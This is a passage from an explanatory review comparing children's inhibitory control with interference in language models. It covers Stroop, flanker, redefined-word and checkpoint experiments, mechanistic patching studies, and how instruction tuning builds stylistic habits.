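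Inhibition training in children suggests that a model tuned on one kind of contrary instruction, such as copying misspelled words, might not improve on another, such as giving a saying a new ending. This is the weakest of the comparisons because the children practised a handful of games, while post-training can include thousands of different tasks. A model therefore has far more opportunity to learn something general.

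The amount of text a model trains on is a closer match for a child's experience than its number of parameters, which has no clear counterpart in childhood. None of these hypotheses equates a child's age with a model's size. A child reads a great deal between the ages of six and ten, but a larger model has not necessarily trained on more text than a smaller one. The PaLM models with 8 billion and 540 billion parameters, for example, trained on the same number of tokens. They were also separate networks, each tested after its training had finished, so the larger model did not develop from the smaller one as a ten-year-old develops from a six-year-old.

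Even the amount of training text is an imperfect match for age, because growing up involves more than practice. Ménétré and Laganaro recorded brain activity during a spoken Stroop task and found different patterns in children aged 10 to 12 than in adults. They attribute the children's performance to immature brain networks as well as slower processing. In contrast, a language model's architecture usually stays the same throughout training, and only its weights change.

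The order of learning differs too. Children can follow simple spoken instructions years before they learn to read. A language model mostly learns in the opposite order, because pretraining comes first. A model might therefore show its strongest interference at a stage children never go through, when it knows common sayings as well as an adult does but has had little training in following instructions.

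## Do language models show the interference that people show?

Language models show interference on text and image versions of psychologists' tasks, often much more than people do. In a text version of the Stroop task, conflicting words lowered the accuracy of 54 models by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 5 points in people, although the gap was much smaller among the largest models. These tasks don't measure how strong each prior is, so they can't show how much a stronger prior matters. In an experiment with redefined words that did measure this, a stronger prior increased interference only slightly.

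### Colour naming in long lists

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave models a Stroop task with real colours. They posted an abstract and *Supplementary Materials* in January 2025, and *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received images of 1 to 40 words and had to either read the words or name their colours. In some lists every word matched its colour, in some every word conflicted with its colour, and some lists mixed the two. Others contained neutral office words or strings of the letter X.

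Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that when colour words conflicted with the colours they were shown in, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of 5 words, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. In mixed lists, accuracy on the conflicting words dropped almost to zero. Dolan gives 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude on 40 conflicting words, but these figures probably come from the mixed lists. When the models failed, they read the words instead of naming the colours. People can maintain 97% accuracy over 1,500 words, according to Patel (suketupatel.bsky.social, Bluesky, 2025).

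The journal's news release, *AI fails classic attention test*, shows a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop task and tried to list the colour of each word, but got only seven right. Despite the resemblance, this is weak evidence of the gap people show between knowing a rule and applying it, because nobody had given the model a rule to follow.

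GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024. Neuroscience News mentions similar results for the 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but the journal's summary gives no separate figures for them. The study included no models from late 2026, so it can't show whether the collapse still happens.

### The Stroop task in text

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared many more models with people, using text versions of 13 psychological tasks and 54 models with downloadable weights, from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. For the Stroop task, the models received the same trial sequences as participants in an earlier study. Text has no ink, so a label gave the colour, and the model had to report the label and ignore the word. All but three models answered without reasoning first.

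The models averaged 92.6% accuracy on congruent trials and 55.5% on incongruent ones, while people averaged 97.6% and 92.5%. The table gives percentages for this and two related tasks. Its last column adds the differences that Hou and colleagues report for nine large models to the human figures.

| | People | All 54 models | Nine models of 27B or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors on incongruent trials | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
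| Stroop: incongruent trials answered with the word | 4.2 | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Flanker: extra errors on incongruent trials | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Go/no-go: responses on trials that called for none | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |

The models gave a wrong answer on 44.5% of incongruent Stroop trials and gave the competing word on 37.6%, so that word accounted for about five in six of their errors. In people, it accounted for a little over half. The excess of word answers appeared in every model family.

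Among the nine largest models, only four gave the word more often than people did. The nine models' average interference was 4 points above the human level, but the uncertainty interval ran from 3 points below it to 14 above. Across all the models, Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend in interference with size. The large models did better as a group, but nine models are too few to show how steadily interference falls with size.

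The flanker average understates interference because many models failed even the easy trials. A model that guesses shows no interference, since conflict can't make its guesses worse. Weak models on the Prize tasks can likewise appear to resist a distraction they can't use. Only 18 of the 54 models clearly did better than guessing when all the arrows pointed the same way. Among those 18, interference exceeded the human level by 32 points.

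The nine large models' perfect score on the go/no-go task doesn't show that they have better control than people, because the text version has no time limit and no button that a model could get used to pressing.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether models that do well on one control task do well on others. They put the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks in one group and divided the other ten among four groups, such as working memory. They predicted each model family's score on a task from its general performance on the rest. Adding the family's scores on other tasks in the same group reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which could easily be chance, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. General performance was closely related to model size, with a correlation of 0.80 between the main dimension of the scores and the logarithm of the parameter count. The results give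 no sign of a shared ability to resist interference beyond the tendency of some models to do better at everything. They don't rule one out, however, because the scores measure overall performance on each task.

### Finding the middle letter

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, tested the flanker task with letters on six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt assigned one response to X and C and another to B and V. The model had to respond to the middle letter of a string such as "B B C B B". An earlier version of the study, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, describes 32 strings and 30 versions of the prompt.

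All six models were nearly perfect when the letters called for the same response. When the flanking letters conflicted with the middle letter, their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, compared with 93% to 96% in people. Even when the models answered correctly, they gave the right answer a lower probability if the flanking letters conflicted with it.

With two possible responses, guessing on incongruent strings gives 50% accuracy, while always following the flankers gives zero. The results are therefore closer to what we would expect from a model that is unsure which letter counts than from one that always follows the flankers. On congruent strings, a model gets the right answer whichever letter it uses, so near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that it can find the middle one. In the 2025 version, de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trouble with the concept of a centre.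 Asking the models just to name the middle letter would help separate this difficulty from interference.

Writing out reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. The table shows percent accuracy for two models and their reasoning versions.

| | Congruent | Incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4 | 47.1 |
| With reasoning | 97.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, 32B | 91.7 | 63.8 |
| With reasoning | 99.4 | 98.5 |

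The reasoning ran to several hundred tokens or more and was just as long on congruent strings. In one case, it included the question of whether "middle letter" meant the third letter or the exact centre. So reasoning may have helped the models count letters as much as it helped them ignore the flankers. The reasoning version of Llama also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra text.

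Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the failures. The six models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people typically manage about seven.

The same researchers used a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, much like the game in which three-year-olds keep sorting by the old rule. The models did poorly, but the two versions of the study report different kinds of errors. In the 2025 version, 31% to 50% of the six models' responses followed the previous rule. In the 2026 version, the figure was 10% or less, and most errors followed neither rule. This test therefore gives little evidence about whether an old rule interferes with a new one in these models.

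### Is the architecture at fault?

Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse in colour naming to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In the interview with Dolan, Patel argues that the transformer has no explicit mechanism for prioritising a goal over a competing habit from the start. Attention can reduce the influence of the printed word, but imposes only what Patel calls a "soft constraint". By contrast, the two-pathway network that Cohen and colleagues built for the human Stroop task had a separate unit for each instruction.

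Poor image reading can't be the main cause. The models read words almost perfectly in the same images where they failed to name the colours, and they named the colours of X strings almost perfectly. That accuracy on X strings also makes it unlikely that the models simply lost their place in the list.

Accuracy fell to about 75% with neutral office words, which don't name any colour. In people, a drop like this would suggest task conflict between reading and colour naming. In models, it could also mean that they have more trouble matching each colour to its position when the list contains real words. Showing each word in its own image would test how much of the drop depends on the list.

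A third possibility is that the models' errors build on one another, as they can in any long output. If a model reads a few words by mistake, its answers so far look like reading, which makes it more likely to read the next word too. This could explain why accuracy per word falls as lists grow. If every word had the same independent chance of a correct answer, GPT-4o would score 91% on lists of 40 words, as it does on lists of 5. It could also explain why mixed lists are harder, because correct answers on the matching words also look like reading. If this explanation is right, accuracy should be high at the start of a long list and drop after the first few errors.

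Patel could reasonably reply that a system with proper executive control would recover from such slips. But in the text version of the Stroop task, the large models showed only slightly more interference than people on average, so the transformer design doesn't by itself produce a large effect on single items. That experiment didn't include long lists, so it didn't test whether control weakens over many items.

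Patel also tells Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task", and expects that more training data would let them handle longer lists. On this view, the models would learn to control one particular habit but would still lack a general form of control. The Stroop task alone therefore can't easily test the architectural claim, because even perfect performance after more training would not count against it. Some models in the study could also run code to analyse the image, and those that did tended to get everything right. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person who blurs their vision so as not to read the words. That is a fair objection if the question is whether the model can suppress reading, but running code would still serve a user who only wanted the colours.

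People show the Stroop effect mainly because they have practised reading more than naming colours. This hardly applies to the text version, in which the model sees both the word and the colour as text, is told which to report, and doesn't have to turn a colour into a name. The task is more like the flanker task, in which one part of the display distracts from another. None of these experiments measured how strongly each model preferred the wrong answer before the instruction, so they can't show how much the prior contributes.

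### Redefining a familiar word

Wang measured this preference for every item in the experiment that redefines words such as "doctor". Each item has about six neutral prompts. Interference is how much the margin of "forest" over "hospital" drops from the neutral prompts to the "doctor" prompt. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, for example, the margin averaged 16.64 in the neutral prompts and was 8.03 in the "doctor" prompt, so the interference was 8.61.

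The model still followed the definition in this example. "Forest" was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital" in the "doctor" prompt, compared with about 17 million times in the neutral prompts. This is more like a person naming the ink colour correctly but slowly than reading the word by mistake. Wang's measure can therefore detect competition that an accuracy test would miss, but a high score doesn't mean the model failed to follow the definition.

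The experiment used 176 items of four types. The last column gives the increase in interference for each extra unit of prior strength, in log-odds.

| Type of definition | Example | Habitual answer | Items | Interference | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "small" means "big" | tiny | 80 | 1.16 | 0.026 |
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 36 | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Other meaning or entity | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 30 | 2.66 | 0.150 |
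| Technical | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 30 | 2.54 | 0.185 |

Wang tested 11 models, presenting each definition as a rule in a game, a glossary entry, a convention in a technical document and an instruction for a single passage. This gave 7,744 measurements. Every model showed interference on average, with averages from 1.31 to 2.71. Interference of this size makes the odds of the instructed answer between 4 and 15 times lower. About a fifth of the individual measurements showed no interference or the opposite effect. Average interference was highest for the game rule, at 3.15, and lowest for the technical document, at 1.75.

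### Model size with the prior held fixed

Wang used a regression to estimate the separate effects of prior strength, model size, tuning and several features of the items and prompts. When the preference for "hospital" over "forest" was equally strong, interference fell by 0.32 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count. This suggests that larger models are better at resisting a habit of a given strength.

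The total effect of size also depends on how much stronger the habit becomes. The same regression gives a slope of 0.114 for prior strength, so, with everything else unchanged:

change in interference = −0.32 × change in log size + 0.114 × change in prior strength

If prior strength grew by 2.8 units for each unit of log size, the two effects would cancel. If it grew faster, larger models would show more interference, even though they handled equally strong priors better.

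The averages for individual models suggest that the total effect depends on post-training.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 | 2.36 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 2.71 | 1.72 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 | 1.67 | 2.56 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 | 2.33 | 1.31 |
| Mistral | 7 | 2.67 | 2.26 |

In both families with two sizes, the larger base model shows more interference than the smaller one, but the larger tuned model shows less than the smaller tuned model. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in any of the four comparisons. The regression has one coefficient for size and another for tuning, so it can't represent this reversal. Two families are too few for a general conclusion, but the table is a reason not to read the −0.32 as the effect of making any model larger.

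### How much does a stronger prior matter?

Wang measured prior strength with a prompt that asks for a word related to "doctor" without giving "doctor" a new meaning. Interference rose by 0.086 for each unit of prior strength before adjustment for other factors, and by 0.114 after adjustment. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted slope is 0.08 to 0.15 in the main analysis, and 0.01 to 0.21 in an analysis that allows for random differences between items and between models.

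Wang's slopes are much closer to 0, the prediction if instructions switch the habit off, than to 1, the prediction if they only add evidence. This holds even for the arbitrary definitions, where the upper end of the interval is 0.28. This suggests that a definition removes most of the prior's influence instead of only adding evidence against it. Wang didn't set out to test these two predictions, though, so this is an interpretation, and it has several weaknesses.

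Random error would have to make up almost nine-tenths of the variation in measured prior strength to reduce a true slope of 1 to about 0.11. That seems like a lot, because the probabilities contain no sampling error. But Wang measured the prior with only one wording for each item, and another wording might have given quite different values.

The neutral control creates a bigger problem. Suppose a model prefers "hospital" to "forest" by 2 units after almost any word, and "doctor" adds another 4. The measured prior strength is 6. But the general preference also lowers the margin in the neutral prompt by 2, so a definition that only added evidence would produce interference of 4, not 6. If items differed mainly in this general preference, the slope could be close to zero even though the definition hadn't suppressed the prior. Wang's adjustment for word frequency should remove some of this error,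 but probably not all.

The models also had at most 9 billion parameters, and the prompts were short and explicit. A definition given at the start of a longer document might have less influence.

Much of the interference seems to come from something other than the measured prior. Prior strength varied by more than 20 units across the experiment, but the unadjusted slope implies that a 20-unit difference changes interference by only about 1.7. The average interference was about 2.2. Perhaps a word with many existing associations is harder to redefine even when the model only weakly prefers the habitual answer used in the test.

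Prior strength had no detectable effect on the antonym items (the confidence interval for the slope was −0.017 to 0.070). These items also showed the least interference. In the tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, their average interference was negative, meaning that redefining a familiar word was slightly easier than redefining a neutral one. One possible reason is that "small" is associated with "big" as well as "tiny", so the familiar word supports both answers. In the day–night task, by contrast, children did worse when the instructed answer was closely related to the habitual one. The antonym prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it, and Wang notes that this wording could account for part of the difference between the item types.

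When a prompt defines a word, even a small remaining influence from the word's ordinary meaning can be a fault. If the prompt gave uncertain evidence about what "doctor" meant, it would be sensible to combine that evidence with the ordinary meaning. As Wang points out, a definition leaves nothing to estimate, because it sets the word's meaning in that document. The model still needs to retain the fact that doctors work in hospitals, but this shouldn't affect its answer wherever the new definition applies.

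### Restoring the instructed answer

Wang used activation patching to investigate where the instructed answer loses its advantage. This method records a model's internal states on one prompt and copies some of them into the model's run on another. Wang tested five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using only antonym items that had shown interference. In the "small" example, the conflict prompt defines "small" as "big" and later asks for a synonym of "small". The neutral prompt replaces "small" in both places.

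Wang copied states from the neutral prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning ("big") and the later mention of the defined word. The measure of success was:

recovery = (margin after patching − conflict margin) ÷ (neutral margin − conflict margin)

A recovery of 1 means that patching restores the neutral margin, and 0 means that it leaves the conflict margin unchanged. Patching all three positions gave an average recovery between 0.92 and 1.06 in every model. At the same layer, the best pair of positions was always the two mentions of the defined word, and patching only those gave 0.59 to 0.89.

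Recovery from those two positions is not very informative in the early layers, because copying both states is almost the same as replacing "small" with the neutral word. The state at "big" is more informative because both prompts have "big" in that position, so any difference between the states comes from the text before it.

Wang then kept the correct states at the two mentions of the defined word but took the third state from another item, such as one that defines "hot" as "cold". Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery was below zero in every model, meaning the margin was worse than with no patching. The next table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B as changes in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

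| Source of the state at the new meaning | Instructed answer | Habitual answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| Another item | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

When the states came from the same item, nearly all the improvement came from a lower score for the habitual answer. When the state came from another item, the habitual answer's score fell even further, but the instructed answer's score fell more. The other four models showed the same pattern. Weakening the old meaning therefore helped only when the model also kept the new one.

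The second half of this finding is less surprising if the state copied from "cold" carries information about "cold", as it probably does. The copied state may then make the model treat "small" as having a different new meaning, which we would expect to lower the logit for "big". Wang acknowledges that a better control would use another item with the same new meaning. Individual logits are also hard to interpret, because adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Part of each fall in the table may therefore be common to all words, although such a shared change can't affect the margin.

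Prior strength made no detectable difference on antonym items, so the patching results don't explain why stronger priors cause more interference. They are more useful as a warning about trying to improve instruction following by suppressing a habit. An intervention that makes "tiny" less likely can look successful while making "big" even less likely, so Wang recommends examining the two answers separately.

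## How do habits and their suppression develop during pretraining?

Models can learn a habit before they learn to suppress it, but longer pretraining doesn't reliably teach them to suppress it. Pythia, a family of base models, got worse at Memo Trap with more training text, and the larger models got worse faster. On a task using sentences with two names, the same family first learned to copy the wrong name and soon afterwards learned to suppress it. Newer models with far more training still switch back and forth between following a habit and following the prompt.

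### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints to see how one network changes as it trains on more text, much as psychologists might test the same children every year. Finished models of different sizes are a poorer parallel to development because they are separate networks. Checkpoints are an imperfect parallel too, because developers usually shrink the weight updates as training goes on, so a late checkpoint differs from an early one in more than the amount of text.

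Researchers often use Pythia for this work because its developers released 154 checkpoints for each model. The main family has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Researchers can therefore compare models of one size after different amounts of training, or models of different sizes after the same amount.

### Four Prize tasks in eight Pythia models

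In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested the eight models on ten of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, at eight points in training between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell during training, and it fell faster in larger models. The same happened on Pattern Match Suppression, in which the model must complete a sequence that alternates between two symbols but ends unexpectedly. After "A, B, A, B, A", the correct answer is another A. The competing response in this task comes from a pattern in the prompt rather than a memorised phrase.

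By contrast, accuracy on Resisting Correction, the task of copying text without fixing its errors, mostly improved with both model size and training. The exception was the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best but got worse late in training.

To summarise these trends, Michaelov and Bergen fitted an equation to the 64 accuracies for each task:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × size + b₂ × text + b₃ × size × text

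Size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and text is the logarithm of the number of training tokens. The last term is the interaction between them. If its coefficient, b₃, is negative, further training helps larger models less than smaller ones, or harms them more. The table gives each coefficient's t value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. A negative value means lower accuracy, and values further from zero are stronger evidence of an effect.

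| Task | Size | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −9.58 | −6.37 |
| Resisting Correction | 5.13 | 5.63 | −1.89 |
| Redefine | 0.60 | −0.79 | −1.53 |

All the effects on the first two tasks are statistically significant. On Resisting Correction, the effects of size and text are significant, but their interaction is not (p = 0.104). The positive coefficients are compatible with the fall in the 12B model, because an equation of this form can't represent a decline that starts late and in only one model. None of the effects on Redefine is significant, although accuracy on that task appears to fall during training in the two largest models.

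The t values probably overstate the certainty, because the regression treats a model's eight checkpoints as independent when each one develops from the last. Michaelov and Bergen also had only one training run for each size, so the late drop on Resisting Correction could be specific to one network. But they note that McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models, where only the largest, with 52 billion parameters, began to get worse on this task during training.

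The Memo Trap results look like the first part of the childhood curve, in which interference grows as reading becomes a habit. They showed no sign of the later decline in interference by 300 billion tokens.

Current models may still show the second half. Pythia was trained on only about a twentieth as much text as the Olmo 3 models, so a recovery later in training would not have shown up. The Pythia models also had no post-training to teach them to follow requests. The clearest evidence that larger models follow contrary instructions better comes from the Qwen3.5 models, which were trained on more text than Pythia and were post-trained.

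### From common words to familiar phrases

A likely reason for the decline on Memo Trap is that models learn short patterns before long ones. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with simple statistics of the models' training text. At first, the probabilities mostly tracked how common each word was. They then tracked how often a word followed the one before it, and later how often it followed longer sequences. The longest sequences in the study had five words. The order was the same in transformers and in two other kinds of network, and larger models moved further from the short patterns.

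In the quote item, "heavy" is a more common word than "fonder", so a model favours "fonder" only once it has learned the five-word sequence "makes the heart grow fonder". We therefore expect the prior to appear some way into training and then strengthen. This is an inference, because Michaelov and colleagues used ordinary sentences that did not occur in the training text, so their results don't show when a model memorises a particular saying.

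### Copying a name before suppressing it

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked a habit and its suppression inside the network. Their prompts were unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the competing answer is "John", the repeated name. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This equals the difference between the two names' log-probabilities, so it is a margin like the one for "heavy" and "fonder".

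The models began near chance, then came to prefer the repeated name, and finally chose the correct one almost every time. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 of 143,000, when the model preferred the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts. Its general text prediction kept improving during this period, and its average prediction error on a fixed sample fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also fell below chance in all nine further training runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined, to an average of 27.7%.

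The earliest point that Michaelov and Bergen tested was step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens. If the Prize tasks had a similar early dip and recovery, these tests would probably have missed most of it.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked at attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Using one set of prompts, they identified 21 of the 144 heads in the smallest of their three main models that seemed to push it towards the wrong name at the low point. On new prompts, they replaced each head's output at the last position with that head's average output on sentences without a repeated name. This raised the margin by 0.80. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so these heads caused part of the error.

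That alone doesn't prove the heads were copying, since they might have favoured the repeated name for some less specific reason. In a further test, Dahiya and Blondin changed the name the heads read at its first mention and left the rest of the processing unchanged. The heads' support shifted towards the substituted name, as expected if they copy whatever name appears there.

The suppression came later. In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that, when replaced, most weakened the model's preference for the correct name. This head attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John". The table tracks this head through the smallest model's training.

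| | Low point | 1,000 steps later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the head's attention on the second "John" | 0.9% | 84.9% | 93.4% |
| Direct effect on the logit for "John" | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |

The head thus did almost nothing when the model was most often wrong, and became active as accuracy recovered. To test whether the head's later learning could cause the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the same head at the low point and changed nothing else. They measured how much of the eventual improvement this produced:

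recovery = (margin after transplant − margin at low point) ÷ (final margin − margin at low point)

For the smallest model, this is (0.849 + 0.753) ÷ (3.790 + 0.753), or 35.3%.

| Pythia model | Margin at low point | Margin after transplant | Recovery | Accuracy after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

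One mature head was therefore enough to reverse the average preference in all three models. Other parts of the models also matter, because the finished models still chose the correct name on 78% to 99% of prompts when the experimenters replaced the head's output with an average.

This is the most direct evidence that a habit can develop before its suppression within the same network. The task contains no instruction, so it supports only by analogy the idea that the same order holds when an instruction contradicts a habit. The habit here is copying a word from the prompt, and the correct answer is the more natural continuation. Suppressing "John" therefore helps the model predict ordinary text, and pretraining directly rewards it. Ordinary text seldom gives a famous saying the wrong ending, so pretraining could strengthen the habit of giving the usual ending without ever teaching the model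 to suppress it.

Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useful only when there is already something to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) also studied Pythia and found a similar order among heads that matter for learning from examples. Heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying appear at around step 1,000. Heads that encode which task the examples demonstrate appear at around step 16,000 and keep strengthening until the end of training. Many of these task heads began as copying heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Task heads are closer to what a model needs for following an instruction, although these experiments didn't test instructions that conflict with a habit.

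### When stored facts overrule the prompt

Copying from the prompt early in training hurts when the copied word is wrong, but helps when it is the answer the user wants. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the second case in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They gave Pythia checkpoints false statements about the capitals of real countries, then asked for the capitals. Early in training, the models mostly gave the capital stated in the prompt. Later they shifted towards the one they had learned, and larger models shifted further. By the end of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter model gave the learned capital in 87% of cases and the prompt's in 5%. OLMo-7B showed a similar but weaker shift, ending at 55% and 39%.

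High scores early in training, perhaps including those on Memo Trap, can therefore come from a model copying text before it has learned a strong prior.

A false statement isn't an instruction, though, and a model may be right to ignore one. Kim and colleagues also found that instruction tuning made both finished models mostly follow the prompt again, so the preference at the end of pretraining doesn't necessarily persist in an assistant.

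To find out why the shift happens, they trained small networks from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people. In one version, each document described a person twice, and the two descriptions always agreed. The network learned to use information in the prompt before it learned to recall stored facts, but it continued to follow the prompt whenever the two conflicted. In another version, they changed 1% of the facts in the first descriptions, so documents occasionally contradicted themselves. As this network got better at recalling stored facts, it began to follow them instead of the prompt when the two conflicted.

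With no conflicting text in the prompt, both networks gave their stored answers very high average probabilities, 0.998 and 0.997. Their priors were about equally strong by this measure, yet only one network followed the prompt when it conflicted with the stored answer. This difference is hard to explain by prior strength alone. It suggests that pretraining also teaches a network how much weight to give the prompt, and that this weight depends on how reliable earlier text was in the training documents.

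The weight a network gives its stored facts relative to the prompt can also differ between facts. When some people appeared much more often than others in the slightly inconsistent documents, the network came to rely more on its stored facts than on the prompt for the most common people, but kept following the prompt for the rarest. Du and colleagues found a similar difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects in a finished model.

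The timing of the shift in Pythia is less certain than its direction, because small changes to a prompt can have very large effects. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 fully trained models on similar conflicts. Larger models tended to rely more on stored facts. But inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the share of answers based on stored facts by as much as 95 percentage points. With a different prompt, Kim's experiments might therefore have shown the shift much earlier or later in training.

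Fouilhé and colleagues also checked whether each model knew the facts. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, so their tendency to repeat the author in the prompt is weak evidence of how they resolve a conflict between the prompt and a fact they know.

### Reversals after trillions of tokens

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from Olmo 3 and Apertus, another openly released family, using flipped labels and other tasks in which a familiar or simple pattern competes with the correct answer. The models repeatedly switched between following the pattern and answering correctly, even late in pretraining. This gives good reason to doubt that more recent models first acquire a habit and then gain lasting control over it.

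One task gives a series of subtraction and addition problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a final problem whose answer breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model got 81% of these final problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was stable throughout, so it had not temporarily lost the ability to do arithmetic.

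Wen and colleagues tested whether the swings were noise from individual weight updates. A single further training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Larger models still followed the examples more often than smaller ones. On film reviews with flipped labels, small models consistently kept to the labels' ordinary meanings, while large models often used the new meanings.

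The late fall on Resisting Correction in the Pythia results might also be a temporary swing. Michaelov and Bergen's last three checkpoints came after 128, 256 and 300 billion tokens, while the collapse and recovery in Olmo 3 took only 40 billion. A temporary swing is a less convincing explanation for Memo Trap, where accuracy declined across several models and many checkpoints.

Across checkpoints, performance on different datasets mostly didn't rise and fall together, which is evidence against a general form of control switching on and off. Even between two sets of film reviews with flipped labels, the correlation was only 0.43. Correlations were higher in larger models, which may mean that they respond to conflict more consistently across tasks.

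Wen and colleagues suggest that simple patterns and more general methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training text affects which one the model uses. They tested this by continuing to train a 32B checkpoint on selected text. Text that had favoured the "next number" pattern in the original run made the model settle on that pattern, while text that had favoured calculation made it settle on the correct answers. With randomly chosen text, it kept switching between the two. The experiment covered only one task, but it supports the idea that a failure late in training can depend on the most recent training text as well as on how long the model has trained.

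The competing methods may share parts of the network. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which learning from the prompt appears and then gives way to a strategy that relies partly on the weights. The two strategies compete but share components, and learning from the prompt can't emerge quickly unless the other strategy is slowly developing. Removing a habit could therefore damage the ability that is supposed to replace it.

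Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to tune afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to different checkpoints of OLMo-1B. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a general test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see this decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any later change in its weights, so the same tuning destroys more of what it had learned. This explanation doesn't require stronger habits, and the test didn't deliberately set instructions against a prior.

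## Does post-training strengthen control or add new habits?

Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions in general, but it also makes the model very likely to answer in one style, with tidy lists, commented code, correct spelling and true statements. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best models followed most instructions that went against this style, but models were less reliable on these instructions than on others.

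Comparisons of models before and after tuning also give mixed results. In Wang's experiment with redefined words, tuning reduced interference in the three models with 7 billion parameters or more and increased it in the two smaller ones. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, tuned models were worse than base models at copying text without correcting its errors.

### How tuning creates a habit

According to *Inverse IFEval*, the people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning usually follow fixed standards of format, correctness and readability. Suppose thousands of requests for advice all have answers with bullet points. By imitating these answers, the model learns both to give the advice the user wanted and to use bullet points. If no user in the examples asks for advice *without* bullet points, the model never practices choosing between the request and the style. In the two-term model,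 such training raises I for instructions in general and P for the bulleted answer.

Preference training can also add habits because it rewards whole answers. If highly rewarded answers often share an incidental feature, the model learns to produce that feature too.

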